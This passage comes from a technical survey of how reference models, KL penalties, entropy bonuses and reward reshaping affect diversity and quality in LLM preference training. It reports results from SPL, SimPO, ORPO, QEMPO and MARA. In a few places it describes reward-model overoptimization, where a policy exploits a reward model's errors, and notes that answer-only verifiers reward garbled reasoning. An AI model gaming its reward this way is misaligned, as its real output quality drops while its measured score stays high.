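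Under SPL, the optimal policy gives each of two answers a probability proportional to π_ref^(b/a) p^(1/a), where p is the share of people who prefer that answer. Setting a = 1 removes the exponent on p, so the policy matches the population exactly if the reference gives both answers equal probability or if b = 0. Otherwise the reference still shifts the policy toward the answer it favors, but much less than under an ordinary penalty when b is small. In the earlier example of preference collapse, the probability of the answer that 30% of people prefer falls from 97.7% under an ordinary penalty to 40% with a = 1 and b = 0.1.

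At b = 0.1, though, a = 1 means a global temperature of 10, and the models in the paper's experiments worked best at temperatures well below that. The paper suggests that label noise is one reason. Raters of its chat dataset disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If so, exaggerating the majority's view removes noise, as taking a vote would. But if raters really do have different preferences, the same exaggeration suppresses the minority's view. One label per comparison isn't enough to distinguish random error from real differences of opinion.

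### Can flattening cancel typicality bias?

If raters favor familiar text, the reward contains an extra κ log π_ref(y | x), and the optimum under a flattened reference is proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^(γ + κ/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

Flattening and typicality bias thus change the same exponent in opposite directions. Choosing γ = 1 − κ/β brings the exponent back to 1 and restores the ratios that an unbiased reward would have given. This works only when κ is at most β. At κ = β, γ is 0 and the reference is uniform. If κ were larger, γ would have to be negative, and the reference would favor unlikely text.

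For responses of about 200 tokens, the earlier estimate of κ is roughly 0.003. Setting γ = 0.97 would then cancel the bias at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.001 even a uniform reference leaves an exponent of about 2.9.

Raising the entropy weight has no such limit. With weights a and b, the exponent is (b + κ)/a, which equals 1 when a = b + κ. However, raising a reduces the reward's influence. With b = 0.001, a would be about 0.004, and the optimum would multiply reward differences by about 260 instead of 1,000. Both corrections cancel only part of the bias if raters' sense of what is familiar follows a different distribution from the reference.

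### Tempering responses and tempering tokens

The exponent γ applies to the probability of a whole response, while sampling temperature applies to one token at a time. Dividing the reference's logits by a temperature, as Ziegler and colleagues did, also works token by token. Token-level tempering renormalizes at every step, so a response's probability becomes π_ref(y | x)^γ divided by a product of per-step sums that depend on the response's tokens. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that token-level and whole-response tempering agree only if this product is the same for every response.

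In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) compare whole-response and token-level tempering by how they weight the next token. Whole-response tempering raises the probability of each of the token's possible completions to a power and then adds the results, whereas token-level tempering adds the probabilities first and then raises the total to that power. Karan and Du used exponents above 1 to sharpen base models, and at those exponents whole-response tempering favors tokens with a few very likely completions. With exponents below 1, it instead favors tokens with many unlikely completions.

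Suppose a model refuses a request 10% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise writes one of 100 equally likely stories. Its effective number of answers, as defined earlier, is about 55. Token-level tempering with γ = 0.5 flattens the first choice, between refusing and writing a story, which raises the refusal rate to 25% and lowers the effective number of answers to 15. Tempering whole responses with the same γ lowers the refusal rate to 3% and raises the effective number to 96.

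Raising the sampling temperature can make a model less diverse. Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature of the distribution over whole responses never lowers its entropy, but they construct a model of two binary tokens in which raising the token-level temperature does. The drop in their example is small, from about 1.077 to 1.053 nats as the temperature rises from 0.1 to 0.5. They leave open how often this happens in real language models.

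The SPL paper gives a different reason to prefer tempering whole responses. Global temperature keeps them in the same order of probability, so the best response stays the most likely. Token-level tempering can change that order. For example, one opening might have probability 0.4 and a single continuation, and the other probability 0.6 and two continuations that split 70–30. The most likely response then starts with the second opening (0.42 against 0.40), but after token-level tempering with γ = 0.5, it starts with the first (0.45 against 0.33).

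The order of responses doesn't determine how much total probability the bad ones have, however, and tempering whole responses can increase that total more than token-level tempering does. Suppose the first token is sensible with probability 0.99 and leads to one good completion, while a mistaken token leads to any of 10,000 equally likely continuations. With γ = 0.5, token-level tempering raises the chance of the mistake to 9%, while tempering whole responses raises it to 91%. This case is plausible because there are often many possible continuations after a model makes a mistake.

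An SPL model does not necessarily reach that target. The DPO-style loss compares only responses in the dataset, which are mostly readable, and training starts from a model that writes readable text. The loss does not directly raise the probability of gibberish. SPL models may therefore stay coherent at high global temperatures more because of the training procedure than because of the formula for the optimum. Reinforcement learning would protect less against gibberish, since the policy would sample its own text and receive the entropy bonus for whatever it wrote.

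Sampling exactly from a tempered distribution over whole responses would require a sum over every possible response. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) approximated this sampling by fine-tuning a model on a range of temperatures, and improved accuracy on a multiple-choice analogy task by 10%. The sum cancels in the DPO-style loss for SPL, so it doesn't need to be computed.

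### Diversity and quality in chat

The SPL experiments held b at 0.1 and raised a, which changed both the reference's exponent and the reward's influence, so none of them flattened the reference alone.

For the chat experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on a dataset of conversations with human preference labels, using global temperatures from 1 (ordinary DPO) to 11. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts to compare these models with the DPO model sampled at higher token temperatures. They measured diversity by the distance between embeddings and by an AI judge's ratings of how much the responses differed in logic and in content. They measured quality by the win rate on a chatbot benchmark, the score from a separate reward model and the likelihood under the reference.

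SPL gave a better trade-off than plain token temperature in all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. It also beat stronger baselines, which combined high temperature with rules for discarding unlikely tokens, in six of the nine. The strongest of these rules, min-p, drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. The paper calls min-p a competitive alternative, and it needs no retraining, whereas each global temperature requires its own training run.

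The paper's sample stories illustrate the curves. When asked for two sentences about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a token temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more, but one broke down into fragments of code. SPL at a global temperature of 2 varied the names and relationships with far fewer broken words.

*GDPO* (Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim, 2024) measured how quickly a DPO model degrades as token temperature rises. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 increased the model's diversity score from 35.3 to 42.8 and lowered its win rate from 51.8% to 46.7%. At 1.5, the diversity score was 50.8, but the win rate was only 20.6%.

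### Repeated attempts at mathematics

The SPL mathematics experiments started with a supervised Mistral-7B model, trained it on UltraFeedback and drew 128 answers to each problem. They used 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from the harder MATH set, divided by difficulty. The table shows pass@128 in percent.

| Method | GSM8K medium | GSM8K hard | MATH medium | MATH hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, token temperature 1 | 85.30 | 48.75 | 69.07 | 27.99 |
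| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 80.17 | 54.07 | 62.66 | 30.62 |
| DPO, token temperature 1.2 | 63.93 | 21.66 | 46.88 | 21.31 |
| SPL, global temperature 1.1 | 81.14 | 58.34 | 62.01 | 29.16 |
| SPL, global temperature 1.2 | 74.40 | 43.07 | 66.96 | 31.91 |

Extra diversity helped only on the hard problems. Ordinary DPO was best on every medium set, and on the hard sets it was still the most accurate in a single attempt. This is because the chance of success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of success in one. Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts the chance of success in 128 attempts from 12% to 23%, while lowering p from 50% to 30% leaves it at practically 100%. On a mixed set of problems, a flatter policy can therefore improve success over many attempts on the hard problems, and its lower single-attempt accuracy on the easy ones has little effect.

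SPL also repeated itself less than DPO. Between 30% and 40% of the DPO model's 128 solutions duplicated earlier ones, and SPL produced 17% more distinct solutions on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH. On the hard GSM8K problems, SPL needed 84 attempts to solve as many as DPO did in 128.

SPL's advantage over a slightly higher token temperature is less certain. It is 4.3 points on hard GSM8K problems and 1.3 points, or fewer than three problems, on hard MATH. The best global temperature differed between the two datasets, and at a global temperature of 1.2, SPL did worse than ordinary DPO on hard GSM8K problems. When the researchers added min-p to both methods, DPO did better on hard GSM8K and SPL did better on hard MATH.

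### Confidence on multiple-choice questions

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers 70% probability. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the supervised model more overconfident. As the global temperature was raised, the calibration error fell steadily and was soon lower than the supervised model's. Temperatures slightly above 1 also gave higher accuracy than DPO.

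This result supports flatter targets but not tempering whole responses. The experiment measured the model's confidence from a single token, the letter of its answer. For one-token answers, tempering the whole response is the same as tempering each token, so in theory a developer could get the same calibration by raising the DPO model's output temperature.

### A case for sharpening instead

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the same loss but used it mostly to sharpen the reference. They argue that because users often sample below temperature 1, it is better to train a sharp policy than to sharpen it afterwards. With a/b = 0.9, the reference's exponent is about 1.11 and the reward also has more weight.

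In experiments that trained a supervised Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback with three random seeds, setting a/b to 0.9 raised accuracy from 26.40% to 28.83% on GSM8K and from 59.63% to 60.93% on IFEval. The GSM8K gain is about as large as the reported spread between runs. Ratios of 1.1 and 1.2 increased diversity as expected, raising average entropy from 1.32 to 1.48 and 1.72 respectively. On programming problems, the model trained with a ratio of 1.1 solved more than the DPO model only when given over 100 attempts at each.

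On GSM8K as a whole, sharper training was generally better even with many attempts. This conflicts only partly with the SPL results, since those gains were confined to the hard problems and DPO was ahead on the medium ones. The findings on how to get diversity are harder to reconcile. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Omura and colleagues found that models with sharper training targets had higher entropy at equal accuracy when sampled at a higher temperature. In the SPL chat experiments, flatter training with sampling at temperature 1 worked better. The tasks were very different, and neither result shows which approach is better in general.

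### Between the reference and a uniform distribution

Other methods lower the reference's exponent in DPO without adding an entropy bonus, usually to improve answers rather than make them more varied. They build on SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token and sets a fixed target margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) interpret SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference in *AlphaDPO*.

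α-DPO uses an implicit reference proportional to U × (π/π_ref)^α, where U is uniform and π is the current policy. Because π_ref is in the denominator, a response that is unlikely under π_ref becomes more likely under the implicit reference, so the implicit reference is not an interpolation between a uniform reference and the usual one. The α-DPO paper describes α = 1 as matching DPO, but setting α = 1 in the loss, before the paper's rescaling of the margins, gives more weight to pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, whereas DPO gives them less.

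An ablation in the same paper tests a flattened reference, U × π_ref^α. On AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3, it scored 56.3, compared with 55.6 for the uniform reference and 58.7 for α-DPO. With Mistral, it scored 28.6, compared with 30.2 for the uniform reference and 32.3 for α-DPO. The search covered α from 0.01 to 0.2, so these references were nearly uniform. Within that range, restoring a little of the reference helped Llama 3 slightly and hurt Mistral. The inverse of the reference, U × (1/π_ref)^α, did as well as the flattened reference with Llama 3 and better with Mistral, so it is doubtful that the Llama 3 gain came from the reference assigning higher probability to good text.

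In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) used a true interpolation between the reference and an imaginary policy that favors the preferred response in every pair by the same margin. They raised the reference to a power between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by the imaginary policy. In the loss, this shrinks the reference's margin and adds a constant. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs and used GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B to score its answers.

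The benefit depended on correcting for length. When the loss divided each response's log ratio by its number of tokens, the mixed reference raised the length-adjusted score from 44.27 to 47.45 with GPT-4 as judge, but only from 61.37 to 61.91 with Llama as judge. In ordinary DPO, the score fell from 41.88 to 40.18 with GPT-4 and rose from 57.78 to 60.67 with Llama, and the average change over all four win rates was 0.04 points. This may be because a reference's margin over whole responses depends heavily on their lengths, so shrinking it also changes how much the loss favors long answers. Zhao and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, evaluated answer quality and length but not diversity, so we can't tell from their results whether the flatter references spread probability over more good answers.

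## What happens when there is no reference?

Lowering the exponent γ all the way to zero makes the reference uniform. If there are N possible responses, each has reference probability 1/N, and the KL penalty becomes

KL(π ‖ U) = Σ π(y | x) log[N π(y | x)] = log N − H(π),

where U is the uniform distribution. Since log N is a constant, maximizing the reward minus this penalty is the same as maximizing E[r] + β H(π), the reward plus an entropy bonus. This is maximum-entropy training. Its optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/β), so equally rewarded responses are equally likely, and none of the original reference's concentration remains in the target.

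Dropping the penalty without adding an entropy bonus leaves E[r] as the whole objective. Any policy that always gives a top-scoring response is then optimal, whether it varies among several such responses or always gives the same one.

| Objective | Optimal policy | Three-answer example at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus KL penalty | proportional to π_ref exp(r/β) | 0.732, 0.261, 0.007 |
| Reward plus entropy bonus | proportional to exp(r/β) | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 |
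| Reward only | any policy that is always correct | q, 1 − q, 0 for any q from 0 to 1 |

The entropy bonus makes the two correct answers equally likely, but it also raises the wrong answer's probability to 6.3%, above the 5% it has under the reference. As with a flattened reference, this problem is much worse when poor responses vastly outnumber good ones.

### The preference-matching regularizer

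Xiao and colleagues reached the entropy bonus by another route. To avoid preference collapse, they wanted a policy proportional to exp(r), and they looked for every regularizer R(π) that would produce it. Maximizing the average of r + R(π), with probabilities that sum to one, requires

r + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant.

At the desired policy, r equals log π plus a constant, so R + πR′ must equal −log π plus a constant. The left side is the derivative of πR. Integrating and dividing by π gives

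R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The last two terms only add constants to the objective, which leaves an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1.

Training OPT-1.3B with this regularizer produced unnatural text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under an ordinary KL penalty. Llama-2-7B degraded much less, with a perplexity of 7.15 against 5.48.

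Xiao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the number of meaningless responses. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about e¹⁰⁸³ strings of 100 tokens. Suppose good text allows two choices at every token, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ e⁶⁹ good responses, and that these have reward 1 and all others have reward 0. Even at β = 0.001, the reward multiplies each good response's weight by only e¹⁰⁰⁰, so all the good responses together would have about two millionths of the probability.

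Their remedy brings the reference back as a filter. Where the reference probability is at least a threshold α, the regularizer is −log π, as before. Below the threshold, it is −log(π/π_ref), the ordinary KL penalty. In the three-answer example with β = 1 and α = 0.1, the optimum gives each correct answer a probability of about 0.495 and the wrong one about 0.009. The result depends on α. At α = 0.3, the second correct answer (0.25 under the reference) falls below the threshold, and the first becomes four times as likely as the second, compared with 2.8 times under the reference.

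The filtered version matched the reward model's pairwise preferences better than the KL penalty did, but it did not make the output more diverse. For OPT-1.3B at β = 1, entropy fell from 1.84 with the KL penalty to 1.20 at α = 0.3 and 0.60 at α = 0.1, while average length rose from 89 to about 257. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates the model on responses above the threshold. The bonus may explain the longer responses, because −log π is a sum over tokens that each extra token can only increase.

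### SimPO

Methods that train on a fixed set of preference pairs can also do without a reference. The simplest way is to delete it from the DPO loss, which leaves

−log σ(β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x)).

Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to maximum-entropy training in the same way that DPO corresponds to training with a KL penalty. The difficulty is that the loss compares total log-probabilities, which depend on length even when the model predicts both responses equally well per token. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the model's log-probability averages −1 per token on both. The totals are −200 and −100, so the policy has to raise the preferred response's log-probability by 100 to match the rejected one's.

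Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dealt with this by dividing each log-probability by the response's length |y|. They then required the preferred response to win by a fixed margin m:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − m ).

With β = 2 and m = 1.6, the settings used for one Mistral model, the preferred response's average log-probability per token has to be 0.8 higher than the rejected response's for the pair to count as even in the loss.

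*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives SimPO from maximum-entropy training by setting the entropy weight to β/|y| and adding the margin. Strictly, because this weight varies with length, it also adds β/|y_w| − β/|y_l| to the reward difference, but this term is only −0.01 when β = 2, y_w has 200 tokens and y_l has 100.

They also propose that the fixed margin serves much of the same purpose as DPO's reference margin. In a DPO run with Pythia 1B, the reference margin averaged over each batch stayed within a fairly narrow range. But single pairs can vary widely even when batch averages don't, and Xiao and colleagues found that the reference usually gives one of two responses to the same prompt a far higher probability than the other. A constant can't reproduce those differences. Length normalization probably removes many of them, since length is a likely cause.

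The table shows what each part of SimPO contributes, using length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores for two 7-billion-parameter models.

| Training | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with a margin of zero | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Without length normalization, the model wrote long, repetitive text and did worse than DPO. As the margin increased, the model ranked a larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but win rates rose at first and then fell.

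Nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy near its starting point, but Meng and colleagues found that the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model stayed fairly small. They credit a small learning rate, varied preference data and the tendency of large models to learn new data without forgetting. They also trained for a single pass over the data. The starting weights and the short training run thus provide some of the constraint that a reference would. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the loss could still, in principle, fall while the model degenerates.

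Dropping the reference also saves time and memory. In the SimPO paper's tests, SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per GPU, though DPO can use as little memory if the reference is run separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters.

### ORPO

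Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, removed the separate supervised stage as well as the reference. They found that fine-tuning OPT-350M on preferred responses only made the rejected responses more likely too. Their loss therefore combines ordinary supervised training on the preferred response with a small penalty on the rejected one.

The penalty uses the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, P, and its odds, P/(1 − P). ORPO adds

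−c log σ( log[odds(y_w) / odds(y_l)] )

to the supervised loss, with a weight c of 0.1 to 0.25 in the main experiments. If P is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the penalty at c = 0.1 is 0.05. The supervised loss is 0.69 per token, almost 14 times as large.

ORPO is therefore still anchored, but to a dataset instead of a model. Apart from the averaging over tokens, the supervised loss equals a constant plus the forward KL divergence from the distribution of preferred responses to the policy. This term favors a policy that matches the preferred responses, including how varied they are.

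Mistral 7B trained with ORPO scored 12.20% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 10.99% for Zephyr-β, a DPO-trained model built on the same base. But ORPO scored below DPO in all four settings of the SimPO experiments, where Meng and colleagues started every method from the same supervised model and tuned each one.

### How much of the gain comes from dropping the reference?

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of the reference by removing it from DPO without replacing it. With the best β for each loss, their Mistral model scored 16.25 with the reference and 12.84 without it. The model trained without the reference ranked more validation pairs correctly (69.7% against 60.5%), but its answers were about twice as long. It gave extreme probabilities to the token that ends a response, and those probabilities differed less between preferred and rejected responses.

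Another reference ignored the prompt and used the supervised model's probability for the response alone, which scored 13.63. In a comparable public result, reference-free ORPO scored 14.7. This beat the 13.42 of Zephyr, a DPO model trained at β = 0.1, but did not beat the tuned DPO model. Comparisons with untuned DPO can therefore make reference-free training look better than it is.

SimPO was not part of this comparison, and its lead over DPO is too large to dismiss in the same way, since Meng and colleagues tried DPO with β as low as 0.01. But in both sets of experiments, removing the reference alone lowered the score. SimPO's advantage comes from length normalization and the margin, and normalization doesn't require dropping the reference. In the RainbowPO experiments, dividing DPO's log ratios by length raised the score by 2.4 points with the reference still in place.

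### Why the same objective fails on the model's own samples

Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy bonus in reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own responses and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well with a KL penalty, the 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized at every entropy weight, meaning that it exploited the reward model's errors and its real quality suffered. At 10⁻⁷ it won about half of the comparisons, close to the 50–55% of good runs with a KL penalty and well above the supervised model's 30–35%. However, a run with no entropy bonus also won about half, so the improvement can't be due to the bonus.

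Without a KL penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its supervised starting point, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, though it did well with the penalty at a rate 20 times higher. The clipping limit restricts how far each update can move the policy, but tightening it from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not help. Both models drifted about equally far from the supervised model, but only the larger one collapsed, so a safe amount of drift for one model may be unsafe for another.

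Entropy rose in the failed runs and was stable or falling in the good ones, so the researchers tried penalizing entropy instead. This prevented overoptimization in the smaller model but was unstable in the larger one.

A KL penalty lowers the reward for strange text that the policy has come to favor, whereas an entropy bonus slightly raises it. Suppose the reward model scores an odd 50-token response too highly, and the response's log-probability has risen from −200 under the reference to −50 under the policy. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 from the reward, while the length-normalized entropy bonus adds 0.05 × 50/50 = 0.05. The bonus would shrink if the response became even more likely, but no term in it measures how strange the text is.

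With fixed data, new responses that the policy generates are never scored, so errors of this kind can't reinforce themselves. Probability can still shift to text outside the dataset, because the loss depends only on the difference in likelihood between two responses and can fall while both become less likely. When Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B with SimPO, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ led to overoptimization and extreme drops in likelihood at every margin they tried, but a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ worked well.

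### Maximizing entropy subject to a quality constraint

*Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces QEMPO, which seeks the highest-entropy policy among those whose expected reward at least matches that of the ordinary KL-regularized optimum. The solution is again proportional to exp(λr), but the constraint now determines λ.

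In the three-answer example, the ordinary optimum at β = 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.993. The most even policy that reaches this level gives the correct answers 0.4965 each and the wrong one 0.007, the same policy that an entropy bonus with β ≈ 0.235 would produce. If there were a million wrong answers, the constraint on expected reward would still limit their total probability to 0.7%, but an entropy bonus with fixed β would let the total grow. If the reward comes from a learned model, however, the constraint doesn't exclude nonsense that the model overrates.

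Pan, Hong and colleagues chose λ by hand, so the guarantee does not apply to their experiments. For fixed preference pairs, their loss is exactly the DPO loss without a reference that Liu and colleagues tested. But they set its coefficient to 0.004, while Liu and colleagues got their best result at 100. With a coefficient of 100, a pair almost stops influencing training once the preferred response is slightly more likely. With 0.004, the log-probabilities must differ by 250 before the implied preference reaches 73%, so pairs hardly ever stop influencing training. One pass over the data, learning rates of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ and choosing the checkpoint with the lowest test loss had to limit the drift instead.

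QEMPO was tested on four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. It raised the average diversity score by 1.2 to 2.5 points on every model compared with a reference-based baseline at β = 0.01. GPT-4o's quality scores, on a ten-point scale, rose by 0.14 and 0.24 on the two smaller models and barely changed on the larger ones. On every model, word choice contributed more to the diversity gain over the baseline than meaning did, though sentence structure contributed most on Llama-3.1-8B. On that model, diversity after QEMPO training was slightly lower than before training (39.2 against 39.5), so QEMPO avoided most of the usual loss but did not make the original model more diverse.

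For a variant that also limits the KL divergence, the optimal policy includes a flattened reference, raised to a power of about 0.71 at the settings used. This variant produced more diverse output than QEMPO on both Llama models but scored lower on quality. Soft Preference Learning was less consistent. Its output was the most diverse of any method on Qwen2.5-7B but the least diverse on Llama-3.1-8B, where it also lowered quality from 7.67 to 6.71.

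### Reasoning training without a penalty

Verifiable rewards weaken the main argument for a KL penalty, which is that it keeps the policy away from text that a learned reward model scores unreliably. A program that checks the final answer against the known solution is equally reliable however unusual the reasoning is.

The penalty can also become large for long responses. If the policy's log-probabilities exceed the reference's by an average of 0.01 per token, the total over a 10,000-token solution is 100. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 1, as large as the reward for a correct answer. Training a model to reason at length changes much of what it writes, so a penalty of this size can discourage the changes that training is meant to produce. Omitting the penalty also avoids running the reference model over every long response.

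DAPO and the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think omit the penalty, while other recipes keep it with a β of around 0.001. At that β, the penalty in the example above falls to 0.1, and the optimal policy can still raise the odds of a correct answer almost without limit.

Without the KL penalty, the starting weights become the main anchor. In the PriFT experiments, which used DAPO, the choice of supervised checkpoint strongly affected the final pass@16. Clipping is a weaker anchor because it is relative to a recent copy of the policy, so many small updates can add up to a large change.

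A verifier can't replace everything the KL penalty did. If it checks only the final answer, garbled reasoning that ends correctly earns the same reward as a clear explanation. The verifier also doesn't reward the model for keeping several correct solutions, and the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe pushes training towards giving only one. Even a weak KL penalty favors keeping the others.

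An entropy bonus could supply that preference, but it needs to be limited to answers the verifier marks correct. When Pan, Hong and colleagues used QEMPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,000 mathematics problems, the model's entropy grew too large and the reward dropped sharply. When an answer was wrong, the model could still improve the objective by becoming more random. They stabilized training by applying the entropy term only to correct answers. The resulting model was about as accurate in a single attempt as one trained with the ordinary KL objective, but it solved more problems when given many attempts, especially on the harder test sets.

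## Can the reference be reshaped only where it is too low?

In the QEMPO mathematics experiment, the entropy bonus helped once Pan, Hong and colleagues restricted it to correct answers. A developer can restrict changes to the reference in a similar way. In the three-answer example, only the second correct answer, which has probability 0.25, needs to become more likely. Flattening the reference raises that probability but gives the wrong answer a larger boost.

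Raising the reference probability of only the good responses where it is too low requires knowing how likely each response is under the reference and which responses are good. Training with a KL penalty already computes the reference probabilities. Finding the good responses takes a reward, or some other signal that tends to accompany good responses to which the reference gives low probability.

### Giving good answers equal weight

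GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), is the remedy mentioned earlier alongside the ratio identity. It takes three steps for each batch of sampled responses:

1. Choose a threshold τ and count every response with a reward of at least τ as good.
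2. Among the good responses, find the one most likely under the reference, z.
3. Leave the rewards of the other responses alone, and replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β[log π_ref(z | x) − log π_ref(y | x)].

Substituting the new reward into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y | x), so every good response y has the same probability, proportional to π_ref(z | x) exp(r(z)/β).

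In the example with β = 0.5 and a threshold of 1, z is the first answer. The second answer's reward rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × log 2.8 ≈ 1.515. The optimum then gives each correct answer a probability of 0.498 and the wrong answer 0.005, slightly less than the 0.007 it had under the ordinary optimum. A developer could get the same target by leaving the rewards unchanged and raising the second answer's reference probability to 0.70 before renormalizing.

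Among good responses, MARA acts as an entropy bonus, because the reference probability left in the objective is the same for all of them. The target therefore gives every good string the same probability, even when many strings express the same idea. If one method of solving a problem has 10 acceptable wordings and another has 1,000, the second method gets 99% of the probability. Longer solutions usually have more wordings, so MARA can favor them.

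Such a target is also hard for a language model to match. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that a model can concentrate on one valid output by learning a single token at each position, but to spread probability over all valid outputs, it must coordinate its choices at every branching point. To match MARA's target, the model would have to give each token a probability equal to the share of good responses that continue with it.

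A small β also makes the correction weak. At β = 0.001, the second answer's bonus is only 0.001. If training starts from the reference and follows the update rule that Sinha and colleagues analyzed, the first answer's lead still grows at first. The bonus reverses this initial drift only if β is above about 0.06.

### MARA on language models and molecules

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the earlier version of the paper, tests MARA on the task of generating either 1 or 2. Ordinary training nearly always collapsed on this task, but many runs with MARA produced the two numbers at nearly equal rates and still learned the required format.

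In the second experiment, the researchers used a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. After training, they sampled 10 responses to each test prompt and scored them with a different reward model. RLOO, which resembles GRPO, is the closest comparison because MARA modified an algorithm of the same type.

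| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct kinds of response | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct kinds of response are about 0.25, so the reverse KL version's lead over RLOO is well within the noise, while the forward KL version's lead is about two standard errors. Both versions used more varied phrases than RLOO, but neither recovered the semantic diversity the model had before training.

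The third experiment trained a model that writes molecules as text. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, drug-likeness and whether software could find a way to synthesize the molecule. Each run could evaluate up to 10,000 molecules. The table shows results for REINVENT, a standard algorithm for this task, with and without MARA, averaged over five seeds. In the amide task, every step of the synthesis had to be an amide coupling, a common type of reaction.

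| Task and reward cutoff | Molecules above cutoff: REINVENT | With MARA | Evaluations to find 100: REINVENT | With MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 1,042 | 1,015 |
| General, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 4,114 | 3,654 |
| Amide only, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 1,427 | 1,407 |
| Amide only, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 4,360 | 3,943 |

MARA was ahead in all eight comparisons, and four of the differences were statistically significant. But the extra molecules were not more varied in structure. On the general task at the 0.80 cutoff, a measure of how many structurally distinct groups the molecules covered fell from 67 to 59.

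MARA's advantage also depended on the weight given to the reward relative to the pretrained model. When that weight was doubled, MARA found fewer molecules than REINVENT in three of the four settings. The chemistry results are stronger evidence for a modest gain in search efficiency than for a gain in broad diversity.

### Multiplying the reference by a guide function

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, reshape the reference without using the reward. Their method, Shaping Anchors for Guided Exploration, multiplies the reference by a positive guide function q(x, y). Like any change of reference, this is equivalent to changing the reward:

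r − β log[π/(q π_ref)] = (r + β log q) − β log(π/π_ref).

The bonus here is β log q, so the optimum is proportional to q π_ref exp(r/β). The product q π_ref need not sum to one, because multiplying q by a constant adds the same amount to every response's reward and so leaves the optimum unchanged. When rewards are 0 or 1, MARA corresponds to setting q to π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) for correct answers and to 1 for the rest. In the example, q is 2.8 for the second answer.

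A guide function that doesn't depend on the reward can't be so selective. If q were 2 for both of the rarer answers, the optimum at β = 0.5 would give the three answers probabilities of 0.577, 0.412 and 0.011. The correct answers would be closer in probability than under the ordinary optimum, but the wrong answer would also be more likely.

Lee and colleagues prove that a suitable q can lift any rare correct answer above a chosen probability ε. The proof rests on the identity

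π_q(y) = π*(y) q(y) / (average of q under π*),

where π* is the ordinary optimum and π_q is the optimum with the guide. If an answer has a probability of one in a million under π*, lifting it above one in ten thousand takes a q more than 100 times the average. The theorem shows that such a q exists, but finding it in practice requires some way of recognizing the answer.

### What the branch variant favors

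Lee and colleagues build q as a product of one factor per token and test three versions. The random version draws factors near 1. The token version gives larger factors, on average, to tokens that the policy considers unlikely. The branch version, their main method, uses

q_t = 1 + s × max(0, H_t − h),

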